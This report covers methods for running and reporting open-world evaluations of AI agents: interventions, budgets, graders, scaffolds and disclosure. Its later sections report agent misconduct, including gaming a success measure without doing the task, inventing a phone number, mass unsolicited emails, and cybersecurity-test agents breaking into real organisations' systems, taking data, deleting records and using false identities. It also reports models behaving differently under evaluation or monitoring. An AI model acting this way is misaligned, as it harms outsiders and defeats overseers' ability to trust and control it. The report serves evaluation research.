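# Designing and Reporting Open-World AI Evaluations: Interventions, Budgets, Reproducibility and Scope of Claims

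## What open-world evaluations are and why their reports need standards

An open-world evaluation tests an AI agent on one or a few long, realistic tasks, and researchers judge the agent mainly by studying what it did along the way. The task may be to publish an app, run a small shop or write a compiler. Researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profits had been running such tests for about a year before *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave them a common name and proposed rules for conducting and reporting them.

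In AI evaluation, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs software, called a scaffold or harness, to pass its commands to the tools, return the results, store information between steps and keep the loop going. An agent's performance therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which adding a missing tool improved an agent's results by more than 10%.

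The log is the record of a run. It contains the agent's messages and actions, its tools' results, any screenshots, and any of the model's reasoning that the developer makes available. On a long task, it can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, the units of text developers use to bill for a model.

Most public discussion of AI progress draws on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually graded automatically, on which many systems are scored in the same way. SWE-bench, for example, gives agents real problem reports from software projects and runs tests on the code they write. The case for open-world evaluations starts with what benchmark scores leave out.

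### How a benchmark score can be too high or too low

A computer can grade a task only if someone has defined success exactly, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that the same definition makes the task easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. This requires an automatic grader, which such benchmarks already have, and Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. A developer can keep the test tasks out of training but still train on very similar ones. The model may then score well on the test and remain poor at work that resembles it less. This is plausible, though Kapoor and colleagues do not quantify the effect.

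Other kinds of inflation are easier to document. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found blog posts with the answers to hacking exercises, or looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. They also cite a review of SWE-bench solutions that had passed the automatic tests, which found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

Scores can also understate an agent's ability. An agent that can do a job on a website may still score zero because a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, blocked it. Faults in the grader or the tasks can lower scores too. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for one Claude model. In their own study of a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the measure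 of consistent success by nearly half.

The budget also affects results. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on each task, and a capable agent can run out before it finishes. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on software engineering tasks by about 25%. No model completed the institute's simulated network attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

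Evaluators can fix some of these problems without abandoning benchmarks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual, so a tight cap is a choice, though raising it is expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in a 2026 overview of agent evaluation, mention a benchmark on which testing several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars. CAPTCHAs are harder to deal with, because a person would have to stand by through hundreds of tasks each time a new model came out. When evaluators repair a faulty task, they must also rerun older models on the new version or lose the comparison.

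For Kapoor and colleagues, the choice of evaluation depends on the question being asked. A large set of tasks is good for measuring average performance. To learn whether an agent can do something at all, an evaluator needs only a few attempts, with a generous budget and a person to clear away irrelevant obstacles. The literature calls the result an upper bound, meaning the best that an agent achieves under favourable conditions, though a better scaffold might still beat it. Kapoor and colleagues want to use such results as early warnings, because they think that something an agent can do only with money and help today may soon be common.

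### The definition and its five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues define open-world evaluations as "long-horizon, messy, real-world tasks assessed through small-sample qualitative analysis". They place these evaluations at the far end of a gradient that starts with single questions and answers, then moves through open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, and agent benchmarks where someone also reads the logs.

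Five dimensions determine where a test falls. The table applies them to two projects. In one, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. The other is the AI Village, in which the group AI Digest gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat, and sets them goals such as raising money for charity.

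| Dimension | Question | C compiler | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms? | No | Yes |
| Complexity and duration | Would the task take a person days or weeks, over many dependent steps? | Yes | Yes |
| Number of tasks | Is there one task, or few enough to inspect closely? | Yes, one | Yes, a series of goals |
| Human intervention | May people help with incidental obstacles after the set-up? | Yes | No, set-up only |
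| Method of evaluation | Does the verdict rest on close study of behaviour more than on one average score? | Yes | Yes |

Carlini's agents worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, so the project falls short on openness. The AI Village runs in a live setting but, according to the survey, has no human help beyond the set-up. Kapoor and colleagues count both as open-world evaluations because they judge by the overall pattern rather than any single dimension. A live setting is not enough to make an evaluation open-world, since GAIA and AssistantBench send agents onto the real internet but are still benchmarks.

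This definition is loose enough that some cases are hard to classify. GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work by hand and an ordinary agent benchmark when a language model grades it. Anthropic used agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser, which is a real setting, but the main purpose was to fix the browser. Kapoor and colleagues would include work of that kind only if someone had documented the agent's role systematically and in public. Their own account of human involvement is not wholly consistent. Their text says that humans intervened in *Claude Plays Pokémon*, in which a Claude model played a video game on a livestream, but their comparison table lists the human role as set-up only. If even the researchers who defined these dimensions can be inconsistent about how much help an agent had, a reader with only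 a blog post is unlikely to be able to tell.

### What the survey of ten evaluations found

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations, dating from February 2025 to March 2026, to see how people ran them. They call the survey incomplete.

| Evaluation | Task | Length and human role | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claude Plays Pokémon* (February 2025) | Play *Pokémon Red* | Weeks; set-up only | Not disclosed | Made progress, then stuck in one place for about 80 hours |
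| AI Village (from April 2025) | Pursue open-ended goals in a group | Months; set-up only | About $50,000 a year | Invented facts and unproductive loops; later models did better |
| Project Vend (from June 2025) | Run a small shop in Anthropic's office | Weeks; monitoring | Not disclosed | Losses at first, later a weekly profit; people talked the agent into giving stock away |
| Cursor browser (January 2026) | Build a web browser | One week; set-up only | $10,000–50,000 | Displayed simple sites; far from production quality |
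| C compiler (February 2026) | Build a compiler | Two weeks; monitoring | About $20,000 | Compiled the Linux kernel; produced inefficient code |
| Epoch office tasks (February 2026) | Do three pieces of a researcher's work | Hours; set-up only | $20–200 a month | Partial success; failed at basic on-screen operations |
| Codex design tool (February 2026) | Build a design program | About 25 hours; set-up only | About $200 | Wrote 35,000 lines of code; no independent check |
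| vinext (February 2026) | Reimplement the web framework Next.js | About a week; collaborative | About $1,100 | Covered 94% of the framework; others found security gaps |
| Training a computer (March 2026) | Train a model to act as a general-purpose computer | Hours to days; mixed | $20–200 a month | Failed alone; one agent succeeded with human guidance |
| Nanochat autoresearch (March 2026) | Speed up the training of a small language model | Days; collaborative | Under $100 | Cut training time by 11% in two days |

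Agents could sustain long coding projects but struggled with tasks that required them to see and click. Cost was not clearly related to difficulty. The experiment on training a computer is the most instructive for report writers. Both agents gamed the success measure without doing the task when they worked alone, but one solved the problem with a person's guidance. A report that mentioned the success but omitted the guidance would have misled readers.

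Almost every published evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues conclude, lacked at least one of four things:

- a clear definition of the construct, the capability that the evaluation is meant to measure;
- a record of human interventions;
- public logs;
- an account of cost and capability together.

The claim is hard to check in full. The paper's comparison table has columns for length, human role, cost, capabilities and limitations, but none for the construct or for public logs, and the paper doesn't tally what each evaluation lacked. The table does show that two of the ten evaluations disclosed no cost. It also matters that the write-ups often came only from the people who had run the experiment.

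These omissions would do less harm in a benchmark, where another team can usually run the same tasks and compare scores. An open-world evaluation may happen once, with a person helping, on a live platform that has changed by the following month. Readers can then judge the result only from the report and any records that come with it.

### The CRUX project and its six recommendations

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) aims to run open-world evaluations regularly and to include what earlier ones left out. In an essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe a team of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, with plans for a new evaluation every one or two months.

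In the first, the App Store run, the task was to build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes. Ten days later, Apple had approved the app and it was live on the App Store. The run cost about $1,000 and included one avoidable human intervention.

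The second evaluation set a harder problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central research questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas language models adopt and one on detecting when data in tables has shifted from what a model expects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw six days to answer each question and write a paper fit for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both. A further run on the data-shift question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's Codex scaffold, showed many of the same failings.

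From the App Store run and the survey, Kapoor and colleagues drew six recommendations, which they call preliminary:

1. State which capability the evaluation measures and what claims a successful run would support.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, and record exactly when, why and how they step in.
3. Analyse the agent's logs as a main result of the work, and publish them so that outsiders can check the analysis.
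4. Watch the run as it happens, for instance with a second agent that flags anomalies.
5. Rehearse with dry runs, to find faults in the scaffold, the infrastructure and the criteria before the run that counts.
6. Report cost alongside capability, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have taken the agent further.

The list is based on experience from a single first-hand run and on other people's write-ups. Nobody has yet compared reports that follow it with reports that do not. Still, most of the items cover information that only the evaluator has, and readers cannot reconstruct it later if the report leaves it out.

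## Stating what the run measures and what would count as success

Before the agent starts, an evaluator can decide what construct the run measures, what result would count as success, who will judge it, whether the run is meant to show the agent's best or typical performance, and what claims a success or failure would support. In a benchmark, the task set and grader settle most of this in advance. In an open-world evaluation, all of these decisions can be left until the results are in, when it is tempting to choose whichever construct makes the result look impressive or damning.

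In the App Store run, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could get an app through Apple's submission process, not how well it could program. They asked for a simple app so that the difficulty would lie in signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public address, compliance questionnaires and any objections from Apple's reviewers. Success meant a published app. As a secondary measure, they counted human interventions, separating those Apple's rules required from those the agent's shortcomings made necessary.

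The table sets out the same decisions for both CRUX evaluations. The last two rows are inferences from the designs.

| Decision | App Store run | Research-paper runs |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Taking an app through Apple's submission process | Producing original AI research |
| Success | Apple approves the app and it goes on sale | A rating of weak accept or better |
| Judge | Apple's reviewers | Authors of the unpublished papers |
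| Best or typical performance | Best | Best |
| A success would support | Agents can submit apps with little help, so app stores should expect spam | Agents can answer some open-ended research questions at conference standard |
| A failure would support | Little, until the logs showed whether the agent or an outside obstacle was at fault | This model and scaffold fell short on these questions despite ample resources |

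Even a well-chosen construct can turn out to be broader than what the run tested, and the claim then has to be narrower too. Kapoor and colleagues had counted handling a rejection as part of the process, but Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run did not test how the agent would handle one.

### The C compiler and the browser

Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux kernel for three families of processor. Kapoor and colleagues report that it also passed 99% of the "torture tests" for GCC, the standard free compiler. A month earlier, Wilson Lin of the code editor company Cursor had set hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents to write a browser called FastRender, which came to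 over a million lines of Rust.

Carlini and Lin were both mainly interested in keeping many agents at work on one project. Carlini wanted to stress-test "agent teams", in which several copies of Claude share a codebase without active human supervision. Lin's post is titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Both projects are strong evidence that agents can work productively for days on a well-specified task.

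Other people tried to use the results as software. The first entry in the compiler's public issue tracker is titled "Hello world does not compile", a reference to the short program that beginners write first. Entry 98 in FastRender's tracker reads "build fails with 32 errors, no releases, no tags, no stable branch". Each is one user's complaint and may be caused by that user's own set-up, so neither measures quality by itself. But the survey by Kapoor and colleagues also reports deeper problems. The compiler's output ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and at around 100,000 lines of code the agents' bug fixes began to break things that had worked.

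Reactions to the compiler were mixed. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) called it the most convincing story so far about what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would have written. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was, in Willison's summary, generally impressed, but he stressed that good software depends on judgment and clear abstraction. InfoQ qualified the claim of autonomy in its title, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026).

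Carlini's success criterion was compiling the Linux kernel, and the compiler met it. People disagreed mainly about what this showed. It is good evidence that agents can sustain a large project, but much weaker evidence that anyone should use or maintain the compiler they wrote. A sentence in the original post saying which of these was being tested would have prevented much of the argument. An evaluator who wanted to test production quality would need a different criterion, such as whether outside engineers could compile their own programs with the compiler and fix its bugs without breaking something else.

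### Best case or typical performance

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 10%, ten attempts give at least one success about 65% of the time. A company deciding whether to rely on the agent needs to know p, but an app store worried about spam may care more about the chance of at least one success, because a spammer can try repeatedly.

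A report of a success therefore has to state how many attempts were made. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, reports publish the success rate over many attempts or per dollar spent alongside the best case. They also concede that when the probability of success p is low, a single success is evidence that the task is feasible but little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

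In the research-paper runs, Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see the best the agents could do. At the original deadline, both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated a weak reject, with notes on what they would do with more time. The researchers gave them another 24 hours. This generous design makes a success less informative about ordinary use but a failure more informative, because a tight deadline alone can't explain the failure. The agents had also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

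### Choosing a judge

The judge that requires the least extra work is a platform that has to make a decision anyway. Apple's approval suited the App Store run because the run was meant to measure whether the agent could get through Apple's process. Approval was a coarse measure of the app itself, since Apple approved an app with a sound toggle that does nothing and an agent-made App Store screenshot with visible formatting errors.

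For research, the nearest equivalent is a conference's peer review, which some developers have used. Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues think this is weak evidence. They cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that get in.

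Kirgis and colleagues instead used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which the original papers' authors graded the agents' attempts on a conference review form. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the paper on personas, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the paper on data shift.

| Criterion | Personas | Data shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
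| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The argument for this arrangement is that the graders had spent months on the same question. The agent had tried to detect harmful shifts in the data using several of the model's internal signals, and none had worked. Nguyen knew from experience that those signals fail, so in his review he could accept the negative results and still reject the agent's leap to the conclusion that no internal signal could work. He also recognised that the test the agent proposed instead was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. A conference reviewer with a few hours and only loosely related expertise might have missed both points.

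This grading method has weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each already had a favourite answer. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this aside out of a real review. An agent could miss the point of his paper and still write a good one. The graders also co-authored the evaluation and helped set the questions and budgets. Each review takes an expert days, which is one reason there were only two papers.

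This matters most when the verdict is close, and here it was not. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so they would have been rejected before review. The agents' AI reviewers had also raised many of the same objections, though more mildly. Because both papers were poor, we can't tell whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one. With a borderline paper, the graders' attachment to their own approach could easily have decided the result. An evaluator who expects a close verdict would benefit from adding a specialist who did not write the original paper and does not know who wrote the new one.

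### The work of checking an answer

First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research, has found that checking the proofs is most of the work, even though a proof is either right or wrong and so should be easier to judge. The project is closer to a benchmark than to an open-world evaluation because each round has ten problems and the formal tests allow no human help, but people do the grading.

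*First Proof* (2026), the project's founding paper, is a good example of how to state a construct. It says that the project tests only the final stage of mathematical research, proving a statement that someone has already formulated, and not the earlier work of finding questions and building frameworks.

In February 2026 the First Proof organisers posted ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some answers were nearly impossible to vet, and that it could be hard to tell how much a mathematician had guided the AI. For the next round, in June, they ran four systems themselves and brought 30 experts to Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions.

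In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it, and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. Only the top two grades counted as a pass. Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended, so the organisers told them that a mathematical error or gap needed only minor revisions if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the fix. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

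The solutions were tiring to read because they tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and hurry over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result in question. The referee therefore had the least help where the proof was most likely to fail. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, described grading as "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Even after grading, the magazine could give the best system's score only as six or seven out of ten, because some answers were borderline.

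The pass mark also did not reflect the quality of citations. Under the June rules, a comprehensible and correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its citations were. Three systems solved a problem from Richard Schwartz by adapting his earlier proof of a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands, and two of them did not cite him at all. All three solutions passed, although the organisers wrote that a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately.

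In the October round, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). The results (First Proof, 2026) show why this was useful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, a university team's scaffold built mainly on the same model, solved nine, and seven of its solutions had adequate citations. Someone asking whether AI can prove such statements should look at different numbers from someone asking whether it can write a publishable paper. However, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, warns against pooling the June and October results into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

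Software can replace referees on some tasks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) requires answers in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step of a proof. This works only for questions that can be stated formally, which excludes most of what open-world evaluations are meant to test.

### Unpublished questions and the option to give no answer

First Proof and the research-paper runs both use questions whose answers nobody has published. An agent with web access can look up a published answer, and a model may have absorbed it in training, so a success would show only that the agent can retrieve an answer. Adamczewski and Bloom report a similar complaint from the mathematician Terence Tao that it is often unclear how much of an announced AI solution was already in the literature.

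To keep its problems uncontaminated, First Proof asked contributors not to discuss them with any AI system unless the provider kept no data. It then tried the candidate problems on existing models and dropped two because their answers followed quickly from published results.

None of this stops an agent from adapting related work, as Schwartz's problem showed. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate it into a new setting. He added that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". The systems translated his paper. Because he had written down what each outcome would mean, nobody could later present the result as more original than it was or dismiss it as mere copying.

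An evaluator should also decide whether the agent may submit nothing. In the data-shift run, the agent's early detectors failed, and it then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, which may have pushed it towards a negative-results paper. They also think a human researcher would have tried something else while time and money remained. The requirement to submit a paper and the agent's tendency to give up early may both have contributed, and letting the agent report that it had no answer would have helped to separate the two.

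First Proof changed its rules on this point. In June, the prompt for OpenAI's model required it to have a complete proof before returning, and a wrong proof scored no worse than a blank page. In October, a wrong answer lost marks and so scored worse than no answer. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered. The penalty did not work on every system, since every solution from the one system built on an openly downloadable model contained major errors. But a bad proof now at least lowered the score of the system that wrote it, whereas before it burdened only the referees.

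### Predictions before the run

Before the research-paper runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The respondents had full details of the scaffold but did not receive the research questions. However, two of them, Africa and his colleague Konstantinos Voudouris, had helped set up the personas run.

| Prediction | Respondents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weak accept or better | Median chance of 30% | Two clear rejections |
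| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Small, underpowered experiments |
| A loop of unresolvable errors | 9 of 11 expected one | The agents got past every technical obstacle but one |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 expected it | The researchers found none |
| Obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers broke the page limit |

The exception among the technical obstacles was a bug in the scaffold, which the researchers patched themselves.

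Predictions like these help readers see which parts of a result are surprising. Most of these well-informed people had expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering, so that part of the result should change minds most, though the two rejections could overshadow it. The rejections should change minds less, because someone who gave each paper an independent 30% chance of acceptance would have expected both to be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The forecasts also ranged from 10% or less to 95%, which makes it hard to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious.

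Writing a prediction question can also reveal that a criterion is vague. The survey asked about a "moderate" bar as well, defined as answering the question in a novel and defensible way, or in a way that impresses the reviewer, without producing an acceptable paper. The median forecast was 60%. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did not substantively answer either question but did produce a few minor findings that interested the graders. They do not say whether this met the moderate bar, which depends on what "impresses" means.

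The respondents were also wary of reading too much into a failure. Asked whether a stronger scaffold could have fixed a failure to reach the moderate bar, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. The later run in OpenAI's Codex scaffold had many of the same failings, which partly addresses that doubt. But it covered only one of the two questions, and the researchers spent less time refining that scaffold than they spent on OpenClaw.

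## Setting up, rehearsing and supervising the run

After settling the question, the evaluator has to choose a scaffold, rehearse the run, and decide what to tell the agent and how much freedom to give it. A mistake at this stage spoils only the result in a sealed test, but on the live internet it can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of real companies.

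### Choosing a scaffold

For the App Store run, Kapoor and colleagues left OpenClaw close to its default settings so the result would reflect what an ordinary user of the scaffold could expect. They wrote their own prompts, gave the agent deeper access to its computer and added a subagent, a second agent working under the first, which checked its output and woke it every five minutes instead of every thirty. With so little tuning, nobody can attribute a success to clever engineering by the evaluators, but a failure would have been harder to interpret because critics could fairly have blamed the scaffold.

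The research-paper runs involved more tuning. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a research log, live figures for spending and remaining time, and a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form. They changed the scaffold only in ways that would help with machine-learning research in general. This rule is worth copying because a hint about either question in the scaffold is also human help, but it would not appear in a list of interventions made during the run.

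A scaffold can also suit one model better than another. Kirgis and colleagues chose OpenClaw partly because it let them switch between developers' models, but in an early pilot GPT-5.3 Codex could not use it effectively, and they moved to Claude Opus 4.8. The pilot is therefore poor evidence of how well GPT-5.3 Codex can do research.

Opus 4.8 also had trouble with OpenClaw. Anthropic attaches cryptographic signatures to its models' reasoning, and these conflicted with OpenClaw's working loop and crashed the session. The researchers' fix restarted the session with a short summary of the error and pointed the agent back to its files, but the agent lost some of its accumulated context with each restart. The data-shift run had 14 restarts and the personas run had five. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, since the two papers were of similar quality and had the same kinds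 of flaws. This comparison is only mildly reassuring, because both runs had crashes.

They expect fewer such faults when a model runs in its own developer's scaffold, though they also cite evidence that good open-source scaffolds do about as well on long tasks. They later did a run in OpenAI's Codex to check that OpenClaw had not caused the failure. A vendor's scaffold gives its model a fair chance, but an evaluator who switches to another vendor's model has to switch scaffolds too, and then can't tell which change caused any difference in the results.

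### Dry runs

Kapoor and colleagues held two dry runs before the App Store run and fixed several faults that could have contaminated the result. They stopped both rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue with test apps, so the rehearsals left out the stage that the evaluation was about. The one avoidable intervention in the main run came during the long wait for Apple's decision, when the agent lost track of credentials it already had. A mock review queue that kept the agent waiting for a few days might have exposed this weakness without adding to Apple's workload.

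The research task was easier to rehearse in full, because a practice paper takes up no outsider's time until someone reviews it. Kirgis and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on both questions with its reasoning mode off. The agents skimmed the literature and returned inscrutable papers within a few days, and the researchers did not think the results were worth the original authors' time. For the main runs, they set reasoning to "extra-high", since agents on the maximum setting had often timed out. The literature reviews and writing were better in these runs than in the rehearsal.

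In the pilots, the agents also committed to an approach after too little exploration, which proved much harder to fix. The researchers barred agents from starting to write their papers in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent then planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when a quick test of the first of its three methods gave some positive results. The data-shift agent continued into the second day, but it had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and settled on its main finding 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

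Kirgis and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 the pilot logs and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made broad changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to address the basic problems.

These failed repairs make the final result more convincing. If poor exploration had appeared only in the main runs, a missing instruction could have explained it. But the researchers had seen the problem, written an instruction against it and then seen it again, so the weakness probably lies in the model or in how it handles instructions over several days. The 48-hour rule allowed one agent to release another from it, and the test would have been cleaner without that exception.

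The drawback of rehearsing on the real questions is that every pilot is another attempt and another chance to fit the set-up to the task. Kirgis and colleagues say their results come from five runs, two of them pilots, but this count leaves out the early trial with GPT-5.3 Codex and the rehearsals that timed out. The omission hardly matters because the verdict was failure, but it would have mattered if one of the papers had succeeded.

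### Telling the agent about the test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Kapoor and colleagues considered hiding the test from the App Store agent but decided to disclose it. They thought concealment was becoming impractical with capable models, and that future agents might come across CRUX's published evaluations while browsing. They also argued that awareness matters less when the aim is to measure capability. An agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

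Disclosure also let the evaluators tell the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Without that explanation, the agent might have struggled alone with problems unrelated to the test.

The argument about capability works for successes but is weaker for failures, since an agent might have worked differently if it had believed the job was real. The research agents knew that experts would grade them against a conference rubric, and Kirgis and colleagues list this as a limitation of the study.

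The argument is weaker still for conduct, meaning whether an agent respects limits, asks before acting and tells the truth. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their framing, which counted requests for help, may have encouraged the agent to invent a phone number instead of asking for one.

In a November 2026 OpenAI study, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the models' behaviour with their behaviour in similar real work, taken from anonymised Codex logs. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test attempts and in 5% to 24% of the real cases.

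These models' success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test than in real use, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. Much seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

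A capable agent will probably suspect a test anyway, and explaining the test's purpose can at least keep it from guessing the purpose wrongly. But the explanation would defeat a test of conduct, because an agent that knows evaluators are watching for ignored warnings will presumably take more care over warnings than usual.

Supervision may itself change how an agent behaves. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored. An open-world evaluation with disclosure and close supervision can therefore show what an agent is able to do, but good behaviour during the run is only weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

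### Agents that acted against outsiders

An agent doing an ordinary task can cause trouble for strangers. Kapoor and colleagues note that agents in the AI Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

The most serious cases of 2026 came from cybersecurity tests, in which the agent has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one such test, which the institute ran 122 times across seven models. In July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents found in that review, and in September Anthropic added a fourth that the review had missed.

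| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs affected | 10 of 122, with 19 unauthorised actions | Seven, in four incidents |
| Internet access | On by design | On by mistake |
| What the agents knew about limits | No specific instruction against targeting people online | Told that they were offline in a simulation; no list of permitted targets |
| Most serious outcome | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using false identities; a human maintainer refused it | Entered real organisations' systems; in one incident, took user data and deleted records |
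| How it came to light | General security monitoring | A search of stored logs, months later in some cases |

AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and did not expect the agents to use it against people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

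AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says several cases came close, and it credits people's vigilance more than any technical barrier for preventing harm.

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its run, adding clues that its surroundings were real, and the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

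These results don't give a rate for agents in general, because the evaluators had asked these agents to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. The AISI runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and materials online that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, but some of its runs may have gone wrong partly because an earlier one had. Evaluators who repeat a task on live platforms need to remove what each run leaves behind, both to protect the platform and to keep one run from affecting the next.

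An agent publishing an app has far less reason to attack anyone, but the same design lessons apply because it also has a hard goal, an internet connection and days to work with little supervision.

### Permissions and instructions

The App Store agent had administrator rights on a virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated in software) and could see and control its screen. Kapoor and colleagues also gave the agent Apple, GitHub and Gmail accounts. The virtual machine limited the damage the agent could do locally, and Apple's rules required a human to take the final step of releasing the app to the public. Requiring a human to take or approve a step is useful whenever an action is public or hard to reverse, and evaluators can add this requirement if the platform doesn't have one.

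Credentials need limits as well. Kirgis and colleagues report that in one of the research-paper runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's code repository. An evaluator can reduce the damage from such a mistake by creating accounts just for the run, setting low spending limits on them, and closing them afterwards.

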